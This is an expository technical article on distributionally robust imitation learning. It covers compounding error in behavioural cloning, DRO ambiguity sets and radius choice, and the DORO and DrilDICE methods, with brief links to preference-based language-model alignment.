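# Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning and Its Use with Preference-Based Alignment

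## Imitation learning and the ways deployment can differ from the demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and game-playing programs, largely because showing a robot how to grasp a cup is easier than writing a formula that scores every possible grasp. The resulting program can fail in situations that the recordings covered badly. Distributionally robust imitation learning methods try to prevent this by training against the worst case in a set of distributions near the recorded one, instead of against the recordings alone. A similar problem arises in aligning language models, which means training them to behave as people intend, because developers train these models on example answers and on people's judgements of which answer is better.

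### States, policies and behavioural cloning

Suppose a car has to steer itself along a road on a trip that lasts $T$ steps. The state $s$ describes the car's position in its lane, its speed, and the shape of the road ahead at one step. The action $a$ is a steering command. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. The transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of the next state $s'$ after the car takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$ and the learned policy is $\hat\pi$.

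Policy and dynamics together determine which states the car gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ has driven from the start, and average over the trip:

$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t .$$

This is the simplest form of an occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state. If the expert spends nine steps in ten on straight road and one in ten in bends, those two kinds of state have occupancy 0.9 and 0.1. Many papers count state-action pairs instead and give later steps less weight, through a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1:

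$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the car, $t$ steps after the start, is in state $s$ and takes action $a$.

In both versions the occupancy depends on the policy and on the dynamics, so a change in either one can move it.

Behavioural cloning (BC) is the plainest method of imitation. It treats every recorded state as an input and the expert's action there as the correct label, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning:

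$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures disagreement with the expert, for instance 1 for a different action and 0 for the same one. BC needs no reward function, no simulator and no further access to the expert. The weak point is the subscript. Training averages over the expert's states, $d_{\pi^*}$, and the deployed car meets its own, $d_{\hat\pi}$. One would rather average over $d_\pi$, but then the distribution shifts with every change to the policy, and as Ross and colleagues point out, the problem becomes non-convex even when the loss itself is convex. With unknown dynamics, the only way to sample from $d_\pi$ is to let the policy drive.

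### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out what this substitution can cost. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a trip, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert in a state drawn from the expert's own occupancy. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

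If the expert is deterministic, the car is exactly where the expert would have been until its first mistake, so the chance that the first mistake falls on step $t$ is at most the learner's error rate at that step. These rates add up to $T\epsilon$ over the trip, which bounds the chance of making any mistake. After the first mistake, the car may be in a state that no demonstration contains. In the worst case, each of the at most $T$ remaining steps incurs a loss of 1. Multiplying $T$ by the $T\epsilon$ chance of a mistake gives $T^2\epsilon$.

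With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which is also the largest cost a trip can have. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a policy that agrees with the expert 99 times in 100. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the expected cost would be $T\epsilon = 1$.

The bound is loose on some problems, but Ross and colleagues note that others reach it. Suppose that the expert's trips cost nothing and that the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, where each step costs 1. If mistakes occur independently with probability 0.01 at every step, the expected cost over 100 steps is about 37. If the learner instead always errs on the first step and nowhere else, its error rate over the expert's states is still 0.01, but every trip costs the full 100. Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a predictor learns to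 continue a sequence from the previous correct output and then has to run on its own outputs. With the same error rate and number of steps, the formula there gives nearly 29 expected mistakes. For small $\epsilon$, the expected number of mistakes in that example grows with $T^2$, so no proof can remove this growth without further assumptions.

### When the growth disappears

For more than a decade this result was the standard argument for having an expert correct the learner interactively. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reopened the question by analysing BC with the logarithmic loss, which sums $\log\big(1/\pi(a\mid s)\big)$ over the demonstrated actions and which practitioners, including those who train language models, already used. Here $J$ counts reward, not cost; the total reward of a trip lies between 0 and $R$; the learner chooses from a finite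 set $\Pi$ of policies and has $n$ demonstrated trips. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound does not depend on the trip length. With a million candidate policies, $\delta = 0.05$, 10,000 demonstrations and $R = 1$, the loss is at most about 0.014.

This does not contradict the older bound, which stays tight for a given $\epsilon$. Because $\epsilon$ is an average over steps, a value of 1% over 100 steps can mean one mistake on every trip or a hundred mistakes on one trip in a hundred. If each mistake ends in a ditch, the first pattern puts every trip at risk. The second puts only one trip in a hundred at risk, so the expected loss cannot exceed 1. An analysis based only on the average has to allow for the worse pattern.

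Minimising the log loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution of whole trips. Standard statistical results then bound the difference between the learner's and the expert's distributions, measured in squared Hellinger distance, by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. For a deterministic expert, this distance limits the probability that the learner and expert disagree at least once during a trip. That probability is the same whether the expert or the learner drives, so moving from the expert's states to the learner's adds no factor of $T$.

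The conditions carry a lot of weight:

- The set $\Pi$ must contain the expert's policy, an assumption with the name realisability.
- The policy must share its parameters across steps, as one neural network used throughout the trip does. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$.
- The total reward must stay bounded as trips get longer. If every step can earn 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly, which is still better than quadratically.
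- The fast $1/n$ rate needs a deterministic expert. If the expert randomises, the rate falls to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with a reward at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure (Walker2d) and an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps and rewards rescaled to keep the total constant. The gap to the expert hardly changed with the horizon, and in the Atari game it shrank. The gap grew slightly in a toy driving task and clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attributed this growth to the longer tasks needing a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. But in all of these experiments the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, which ensured realisability, and this is not guaranteed when the demonstrator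 is human.

Without realisability, the error can again grow with the trip length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, constructed problems in which the best available policy is within $\epsilon^2$ of the expert in squared Hellinger distance (this $\epsilon$ is not the error rate from before), while log-loss BC's distance grows like $\epsilon^2 T$ until it reaches a constant. They also proved that any objective built as a sum of per-step losses incurs a factor of order $T$ in the worst case. An estimator without that factor exists, but it is computationally impractical. Realisability can fail in ordinary situations, such as when the expert used a sensor or a memory that the learner lacks, or when a small model is copying a large one.

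Continuous actions, such as steering angles, cause a different difficulty. A learner can come close to a deterministic expert's angle but will practically never match it exactly, so the probabilistic distances in the favourable theorem cannot be made small. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that the error in deployment can then exceed the error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in the horizon. Their result applies to smooth, deterministic learned policies, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Plain BC avoids the problem if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The result relies on worst-case constructions, so it shows that exponential growth is possible but not how common it is. Walker2d also has continuous actions and showed no such growth.

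### Four sources of mismatch

So far the demonstrations themselves have been faultless. In practice they may not be, and it helps to split the probability of a recorded step into its factors:

$$p(s,a,s') = d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Data skew affects only $d(s)$. The demonstrated actions are right, but the dataset contains states in different proportions than the expert would visit them. Suppose a company records mostly on motorways, so that bends make up 1% of its data but 10% of the expert's normal driving, and the learned policy errs on 0.5% of straight-road states and 10% of bends. The error rate is about 0.6% on the dataset but 1.45% under the expert's occupancy, which is the rate to use in the $T^2\epsilon$ bound. Skew would not affect a policy that copied the expert perfectly everywhere. It does harm because limited data and limited models force a trade-off between accuracy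 in different states, and training weights those states by the dataset's proportions instead of the expert's. *ROIL Robust Offline Imitation Learning without Trajectories* and *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, which introduces the DrilDICE algorithm, both address this case.

Under dynamics shift, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ changes between recording and deployment. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, give the example of a car trained only on dry, sunny roads that then has to drive in a blizzard, where a normal turn can end in a crash. Even if the expert's policy is the same in both conditions, its occupancy differs because the same steering leads to different states. If the states the expert visits in snow do not overlap with those it visits on dry roads, even infinitely many dry-road demonstrations do not determine its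 actions in snow.

Unreliable demonstrations have the wrong $\pi(a\mid s)$. A tired driver cuts corners, or a faulty logger stores each steering command half a second late. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because BC then converges on the faulty behaviour. An expert can also be too well informed. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to assign arriving patients to physicians, using optimisation programs as the experts. Policies trained on an expert with full information did consistently worse than those trained on an expert that planned under uncertainty. The full-information expert based its choices on facts that the learner could not see. This evidence comes from one scheduling problem, but the mechanism looks general and overlaps with the failure of realisability described by Rohatgi and colleagues.

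Policy-induced shift is the compounding error described in the earlier sections. It can occur even when the data and the environment are both perfect. The state distribution changes from $d_{\pi^*}$ to $d_{\hat\pi}$ because the learner's small errors carry the car towards the kerb, where the expert almost never drove and so left few examples of how to steer back. Unlike the other mismatches, this one changes whenever the policy being trained changes.

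The literature does not distinguish these mismatches very well. "Covariate shift" means policy-induced shift in the paper by Gawas and colleagues and data skew in the abstract of *ROIL*. The DrilDICE abstract uses the term for both and says that skewed collection makes the learner's departure from the expert worse. The distinction matters because a remedy for one mismatch may do nothing for another. Giving bends more weight in training compensates for a shortage of bends in the data, but it cannot correct an incorrectly recorded steering command or supply experience of ice. The DrilDICE paper lists changed transitions and noisy demonstrations as cases its method does not cover.

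Language models fit the same description. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the dynamics append that token to the text. Rohatgi and colleagues treat next-token prediction as a special case of BC. After general training on text, developers commonly train a model on demonstrations, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then on preferences, which are pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the model on such pairs without a separate reward model. SFT and DPO, as described here, both depend on fixed datasets. The demonstrations contain the states that their writers produced, not the ones that the model will reach through its own text, and the comparisons come from particular people judging particular answers. A preference shift occurs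 when the people or the criteria at deployment differ from those behind the comparisons, so that the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another changes even if the prompts and answers stay the same.

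## How worst-case training works and where it fails

If engineers knew that bends make up 1% of the motorway company's data but 10% of the expert's driving, they could correct the data by counting each recorded bend ten times and each straight-road state about 0.91 times. Usually they know only that the proportions are somewhat wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead considers a set of possible distributions and trains for the worst one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand.

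### From a worst case to weights on data

Let $\hat P$ be the distribution that gives each of the $N$ demonstrated pairs $(s_i,a_i)$ probability $1/N$, and let $\mathcal U$ be the ambiguity set, a collection of distributions near $\hat P$. DRO solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\pi;s,a)\big].$$

One can read this as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the distribution in $\mathcal U$ on which that policy has the highest loss. If $\mathcal U$ contains only $\hat P$, the adversary has no choice and the problem is ordinary BC. If $\mathcal U$ contains every distribution over the demonstrated pairs, the adversary puts all the probability on the pair with the highest loss. The radius $\rho$ sets where $\mathcal U$ falls between these extremes.

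Many ambiguity sets use an f-divergence, which measures distance through probability ratios. Write $w_i = Nq_i$ for the ratio between the adversary's probability for example $i$ and the original $1/N$, and $\ell_i$ for the policy's loss there. The divergence is then the average of $f(w_i)$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, write the inner maximum as

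$$\max_{w\ge 0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_i w_i=1,\qquad \frac1N\sum_i f(w_i)\le\rho .$$

The adversary only reweights the data. Each training step computes the losses, solves for the weights that maximise the weighted loss, and takes an ordinary gradient step on that loss with the weights held constant. This is valid by Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of the weighted loss at the maximising weights.

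For KL divergence, $f(w)=w\log w$. Attaching a multiplier $\lambda$ to the radius constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero gives exponential weights:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}} .$$

The multiplier acts as a temperature: the lower it is, the more the weight concentrates on high losses. Hu and colleagues find it by binary search, adjusting $\lambda$ until the divergence equals the radius. Equivalently, one can minimise a function of a single variable:

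$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda>0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

This dual form keeps the computation for KL sets small even when $N$ is large. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) uses the dual form outside imitation learning to reweight samples from a Bayesian posterior.

Suppose four groups of states each make up a quarter of the data, with average losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the adversary can reweight only whole groups. At a temperature of 0.5, it multiplies each easy group's weight by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ and the hard group's by $e^{1.8}\approx6.05$, then normalizes. The hard group's weight rises from 0.25 to $6.05/(3\times1.22+6.05)\approx0.62$, and each easy group's falls to about 0.13. The objective rises from 0.30 to about 0.60. The KL divergence between the new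 and old weights is about 0.31, so setting the KL radius to that value would give the same temperature. The hard group's weight would be 0.28 at a temperature of 5 and 0.999 at 0.1.

Fixing the temperature and fixing the radius have different effects as the losses fall during training. Suppose training divides all four losses by ten. If the temperature is fixed at 0.5, the hard group's weight drops back to 0.28, and the method is close to ordinary averaging. If the radius is fixed at 0.31 instead, the temperature falls to 0.05 and the weight stays at 0.62.

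### Other distances and named groups

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from the lowest losses to the highest. In the four-group example, the hard group's weight becomes 0.45 and the objective 0.46. For a set restricted to the recorded data, Kuhn and colleagues describe the worst case with radius $\rho$ as $\rho$ times the largest loss plus $1-\rho$ times the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which here is the average loss over the worst $1-\rho$ of the data. One wildly wrong record therefore has a weight of at least $\rho$ in the objective, however large the dataset.

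With the $\chi^2$-divergence, where $f(w)=(w-1)^2$, the worst case is the mean loss plus $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$ as long as every weight stays positive, so the method penalises unequal losses. With $\rho=0.5$, the example gives $0.30+\sqrt{0.5\times0.12}\approx0.54$. At small radii, KL gives nearly the same penalty, with $2\rho$ in place of $\rho$.

A Wasserstein adversary moves the data points themselves. The user first defines the cost of moving a point from one place to another, for instance the distance between two positions in a lane. The Wasserstein distance is the least total cost of turning one distribution into the other, which Kuhn and colleagues compare to moving a pile of sand. For a smooth loss and a small radius $r$, they give the approximation

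$$\max_{W_2(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+r\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\|\nabla\ell\|^2\big]},$$

where the gradient is with respect to the data, not the model's parameters, and $W_2$ charges the squared distance. To see where the gradient comes from, take two recorded states, one where the loss is flat and one where it rises by 3 per metre, and a radius of 0.1 metres. The adversary leaves the first alone and moves the second 0.14 metres uphill, which adds about 0.21 to the average loss. Penalising the gradient thus makes the policy's loss change slowly around the recorded states. It is only a first-order approximation, so at larger radii it can miss a sharp rise in loss a little further away.

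Sometimes engineers know which kinds of data might become more common. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, label every training example with a group and let the adversary mix the groups in any proportions. The worst mixture puts everything on one group, so group DRO minimises

$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\pi;s,a)\big],$$

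which is 0.9 in the four-group example. There is no radius, and the choice of groups does its work. Hu and colleagues use groups too but keep a radius on how far their proportions may move. For four equal groups, their KL version turns into group DRO once the radius reaches $\log 4\approx1.39$, enough to put all the weight on one quarter of the data.

### What the bound covers

The trained policy's expected loss under any distribution $Q$ in the ambiguity set is at most the value of the inner maximum. This follows from the definition of a maximum, so it requires no assumptions about the model or the optimiser. The bound does not limit the expected loss under distributions outside the set, or the loss at any single state.

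In imitation learning, the bound applies to the policy's disagreement with the expert, not to its performance over a whole trip. If the expert's true occupancy lies in the set and the loss is at least 1 whenever the policy picks a different action from the expert, the robust objective bounds the error rate $\epsilon$ under that occupancy. This bound can be substituted into Ross and Bagnell's $T^2\epsilon$ bound, but the factor $T^2$ remains. Policy-induced shift is harder to cover because the set stays centred on the demonstrations.

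The inner maximum is computed from a finite sample, so the true expected loss can still exceed the robust optimum. In *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, Sutter, Krause and Kuhn proved that with $N$ independent samples and radius $r$, the chance of this falls roughly as $e^{-rN}$. They measure relative entropy from the data to the adversary's distribution, the opposite direction from the KL example. If the data can take only $K$ different values, the chance is at most $e^{-rN}(N+1)^K$. With $r=0.01$, 10,000 samples and $K=10$, this bound is about 0.0004, but with $K=11$ it exceeds 1 and is useless. The "true" distribution in this theorem is the one closest to the training distribution that fits some known facts about deployment, such as the average age of the patients. The theorem therefore covers sampling error but assumes that the shift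 has been described correctly.

### Choosing the radius

A radius can cover both sampling error and a shift between the training and deployment distributions. Sampling error shrinks with more data, so a radius that covers only sampling error can shrink too. For the relative-entropy set that Sutter and colleagues use, Kuhn and colleagues report that a radius falling as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples, gives the tightest bound at a fixed confidence level in large samples. Sutter and colleagues note that a constant radius leaves the estimate biased even with unlimited data. Hu and colleagues keep the radius constant because more data does not reduce distribution shift. For example, a fleet that moves to a country with more bends in its roads faces the same shift whether it has a thousand recordings or a million.

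In the motorway example, going from 1% bends to 10% takes a KL radius of about 0.145. The same change is 0.09 in total variation and about 0.82 in $\chi^2$, so a radius is meaningful only for a given distance measure. The policy errs on 0.5% of straight-road states and 10% of bends. If the adversary can change only the proportions of the two, a KL radius of 0.05 lets it raise bends to about 5.5%. This radius is too small, because the resulting worst-case error is 1.0%, while the actual error under the expert's occupancy is 1.45%. A radius of 1 is too large, because it lets bends rise to about 36%, and a policy with limited capacity then loses accuracy on straight roads by training for a mixture that never occurs.

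One rule chooses the size of the uncertainty set based on the smallest group that needs protection. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses $\alpha$ for that group's share of the data. Moving all the probability onto the group multiplies its weights by $1/\alpha$. If the set allows those weights, the group's average loss cannot exceed the robust objective, and no one has to know which examples belong to the group. CVaR over the worst $\alpha$ of the data satisfies this condition. For a $\chi^2$ set with $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, *DORO* sets the radius to $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$, or 40.5 for a 10% group. This is very cautious, because weights of 10 on a tenth of the data and 0 on the rest give a divergence of only 4.5.

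Zhai and colleagues' own experiments did not favour the rule. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the smallest group was about 0.8% of the data, but the plain robust methods reached their best worst-group accuracy with $\alpha$ at 10% for CVaR and 30% for $\chi^2$. These values correspond to much smaller radii than the theory prescribes. Zhai and colleagues found them using a validation set with group labels, and could not find a satisfactory way to choose between models without such labels. Hu and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to estimate both the ordinary error and its variation between groups, then picking the radius that balances the two, but this also needs group labels. Although these methods can train without knowing the shift, setting the radius still seems to require a fair amount of knowledge about it.

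### States that the data do not contain

Under KL or the ordinary $\chi^2$-divergence, a distribution that gives any probability to a state-action pair outside the data is infinitely far from the empirical distribution $\hat P$, because the ratio $q/p$ has zero in the denominator. The adversary cannot choose such a distribution at any finite radius. If a car's training data contains only dry-road recordings, a larger radius only allows the adversary to shift more weight among those recordings.

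Uncertainty sets based on total variation or the reversed relative entropy can include state-action pairs that don't appear in the data. Much of the literature excludes these pairs by restricting the set to the support of the data. Without this restriction, an adversary could pair an unrecorded state with an action that no expert would take, and the log loss there can be arbitrarily large.

The usual way to cover unrecorded states is a Wasserstein set, which can place probability on states near the recorded ones. If the demonstrations stay in the middle of the lane, the adversary can move some of them half a metre towards the kerb. The cost function typically forbids changing the action label, so the car has to steer at the new position as the expert steered at the old one. This is reasonable for a shift of a few centimetres but wrong near the kerb, where the expert would steer back. Wasserstein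 robustness makes a policy steady around its data, but it cannot teach a recovery that nobody demonstrated. It also depends on a sensible measure of distance. Metres and degrees work for a car, but for text somebody has to decide which sentences count as close.

### Robust classifiers that equal the ordinary one

Even when the data contain every relevant state, DRO may produce the same classifier as ordinary training. Hu and colleagues proved this first for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this loss, an f-divergence adversary does best by moving probability from right answers to wrong ones. How much it can move depends only on the total error rate, so classifiers rank in the same order by worst-case error as by ordinary error, until the worst case reaches 100%.

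Suppose policy A errs on every bend and nowhere else, while policy B errs on 2% of bends and 2% of straights. If 1% of the states in the data are bends, A's error rate is 1% and B's is 2%. An adversary with a KL radius of 0.145 can raise these to about 10% and 13%, so A still looks better. But under the expert's occupancy, where 10% of states are bends, A's error rate is 10% and B's is still 2%. The adversary raises B's error rate by giving more weight to all the states where B errs, which no change in the proportion of bends could do.

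Training normally uses a smooth substitute such as the log loss, so Hu and colleagues extended the analysis to such losses. With unlimited data and a model class that includes every function, at least one robust solution makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. For finite data and models with a single numerical output, including deep networks, every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss. A steeper loss reacts more strongly to large errors, which makes the model sensitive to outliers without making its decisions robust. The consequence is milder for regression, for instance when a policy predicts a steering angle and is judged by squared error in both training and deployment. The robust objective then protects against the error measured in deployment, though outliers remain a problem.

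Hu and colleagues respond by giving every example in a group the same weight. They tested this on eight datasets with linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5, using the class labels as groups. On a letter-recognition task, the worst-case error over shifts in the class proportions was 36.6% for ordinary training, 34.7% for unstructured DRO and 22.5% with groups. Ordinary error rose from 14.3% with ordinary training to 15.2% with unstructured DRO and 19.3% with groups. In four further tests with finer groups, unstructured DRO had a higher worst-case error than ordinary training in all four. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the grouped method had an advantage, because its test allowed exactly the shifts it had trained for. Even with this advantage, it brought no improvement on one satellite-image task.

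One way to restrict the adversary is to use groups. When training a policy, another is to use a flow constraint, which allows only state proportions that some policy could produce.

### Models that already fit the data

Reweighting has no effect if every training loss is zero, because the worst weighted average is then zero too. Large neural networks often come close to zero loss on their training data. Sagawa and colleagues examined this problem on three tasks with misleading cues. In Waterbirds, a model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model recognises blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions.

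With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. On the worst group of new examples, both scored 41.1% on CelebA, while on MultiNLI ordinary training scored 65.7% and group DRO 66.4%. On Waterbirds, however, ordinary training scored 60.0% and group DRO 76.9%, so the group weights can still have some influence on which solution training finds, even when the fit is nearly perfect.

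Sagawa and colleagues got much larger gains by stopping the models from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a heavy penalty on large parameters (an $\ell_2$ penalty) or by ending training early:

| Task and restriction | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
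| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under ordinary training, the restriction harms the rare group, because a model that cannot fit all the data fits that group less well. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 0.6 and 2.8 points. The remedy also depends on the model, since a stronger $\ell_2$ penalty did not help BERT, the language model used on MultiNLI.

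Small groups also generalise worse. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This term is ten times as large for a group of 56 examples as for one of 5,600, so training still prioritises the smaller group even when its training loss is low.

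All of these models were classifiers. People act differently in the same situation, so the log loss of a policy that copies a human may not approach zero unless the model memorises its examples. The experiments are therefore most relevant to imitation when a large network makes many passes over a small set of demonstrations.

### Rare cases and wrong labels

A high loss can mean that an example is rare and the policy has not learned it yet, or that its label is wrong. Robustness to shift requires more weight on high-loss examples, while robustness to noise requires less, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two cases.

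With exponential weights, a small number of corrupted examples can dominate training. Suppose a faulty logger has corrupted 1% of the steering commands, and the loss is 3 on those and 0.1 on the others. At a temperature of 0.5, the corrupted 1% gets 77% of the weight, so the policy mostly learns to reproduce the fault. Something similar happens where the expert chooses at random. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even a perfect imitator has a log loss of 0.69 there, and the adversary keeps giving those examples extra weight even though no policy can do better on them.

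Zhai and colleagues showed the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Two robust methods, CVaR and $\chi^2$, did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated between passes over the data. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time removing the 200 that an ordinary model fitted worst. On the remaining data, both robust methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels hurt ordinary training slightly and the robust methods badly. The flipping experiment is better evidence than the removal because the researchers knew which labels were wrong, whereas the removal may well have discarded some hard but correct examples along with the errors.

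Their method, DORO, combines the two aims by discarding the fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applying DRO to the rest. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% for ordinary training, 66.4% for CVaR and 72.2% for CVaR with DORO. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. These are the best results from a search over $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, which again used group labels in the validation set.

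The method works only if errors have higher losses than the rare cases that matter. If bends are 1% of the data and $\epsilon$ is also 1%, DORO may discard every bend. The theoretical guarantee is also weak. Zhai and colleagues bound the worst group's loss by the larger of three times the DORO objective and $3\alpha^{-1}\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the average squared loss. For a group that makes up 10% of the data ($\alpha=0.1$) and $\epsilon=0.01$, the second term is about $3.0\sigma$. The definition of $\sigma$ already limits that group's loss to $3.2\sigma$, so the theorem adds very little.

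*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) develops a smoother form of DRO and adds a filter like DORO's, because the smoother form still gives outliers too much influence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO's algorithm because it has no proof of convergence and can fail on a problem as basic as estimating a mean from contaminated data. A better algorithm could address these objections and improve the error rates, but no algorithm can distinguish a rare correct action from a recording error if both look the same in the data. Distinguishing them requires further information, such as a second demonstration of the same situation or a record of which sensor was faulty. Robust versions of DPO have the same problem, since an unusual preference label may come from a minority of users or from a careless click.

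## Demonstrations collected in the wrong proportions

Suppose a car's recorder often cuts out in bends. Every surviving record includes the expert's steering command and the state that followed it, but bends make up 1% of the records instead of 10%. Seo, Lee and colleagues designed DrilDICE for this kind of skew in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (NeurIPS 2024). The algorithm trains against the worst case among only those state proportions that some policy could produce.

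### How skew hides an error

Seo and colleagues adapt an example by Ross and Bagnell to show that a low training loss on skewed data doesn't guarantee good performance. An episode lasts $H$ steps and starts in state $s_1$. The expert's action there leads to $s_2$, where the expert stays. The learner copies the expert in $s_2$, but in $s_1$ it picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon H$. After a wrong action, it gets stuck in a third state and earns nothing for the whole episode, while the expert earns 1 per step.

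With $H=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, one trip in ten goes wrong, so the learner loses 10 of the 100 available points on average. The expert spends 1% of its time in $s_1$, so the learner's error rate on the expert's states is 0.1%. The bound, $H^2$ times the error rate, is exactly 10. If $s_1$ makes up only 0.01% of the dataset, the measured error rate falls to 0.001% and the bound falls to 0.1, a hundredth of the true loss. Making $s_1$ rarer in the dataset would lower this figure further without changing how the learner performs.

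### What the adversary may choose

Let $C_\pi(s)$ be the policy's loss in state $s$, $d_D$ the distribution of the dataset and $d_E$ the expert's discounted occupancy. The policy should have a low average loss under $d_E, but $d_E$ is unknown. An adversary free to choose any distribution over states puts all the probability on the state with the highest loss, as in ordinary DRO with no limit on the radius. That state may be one the expert rarely visits, or one where the model can't represent the right action. Training then neglects the other states. Seo and colleagues call this approach adversarially weighted BC.

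DR-BC, a method designed for changed dynamics, uses a total variation ball around the data. The ball limits how much probability the adversary can move, but not where it goes. A radius of 0.09 is just large enough to restore the missing bends, but the adversary can instead use it to put more weight on the hardest straight-road states, in a combination that no driver would produce.

DrilDICE therefore adds the flow constraint, which ties the visits to each state to the visits to the states before it:

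$$d(s)=\gamma\sum_{u,b}d(u,b)\,P(s\mid u,b)+(1-\gamma)\,\rho_0(s).$$

The left side is the share of visits that state $s$ receives. The right side adds the visits that arrive from a state $u$ after an action $b$ to the trips that start in $s$, where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Suppose that under the expert's steering one straight-road step in nine leads into a bend, that every bend lasts one step, that trips start on a straight road and that $\gamma=0.99$. The constraint for bends is then $d(\text{bend})=0.99\times\tfrac19\,d(\text{straight})$, so bends receive about 9.9% of visits. An adversary cannot make bends half of all visits, because a straight-road share of one half would allow bends a share of only 5.5%.

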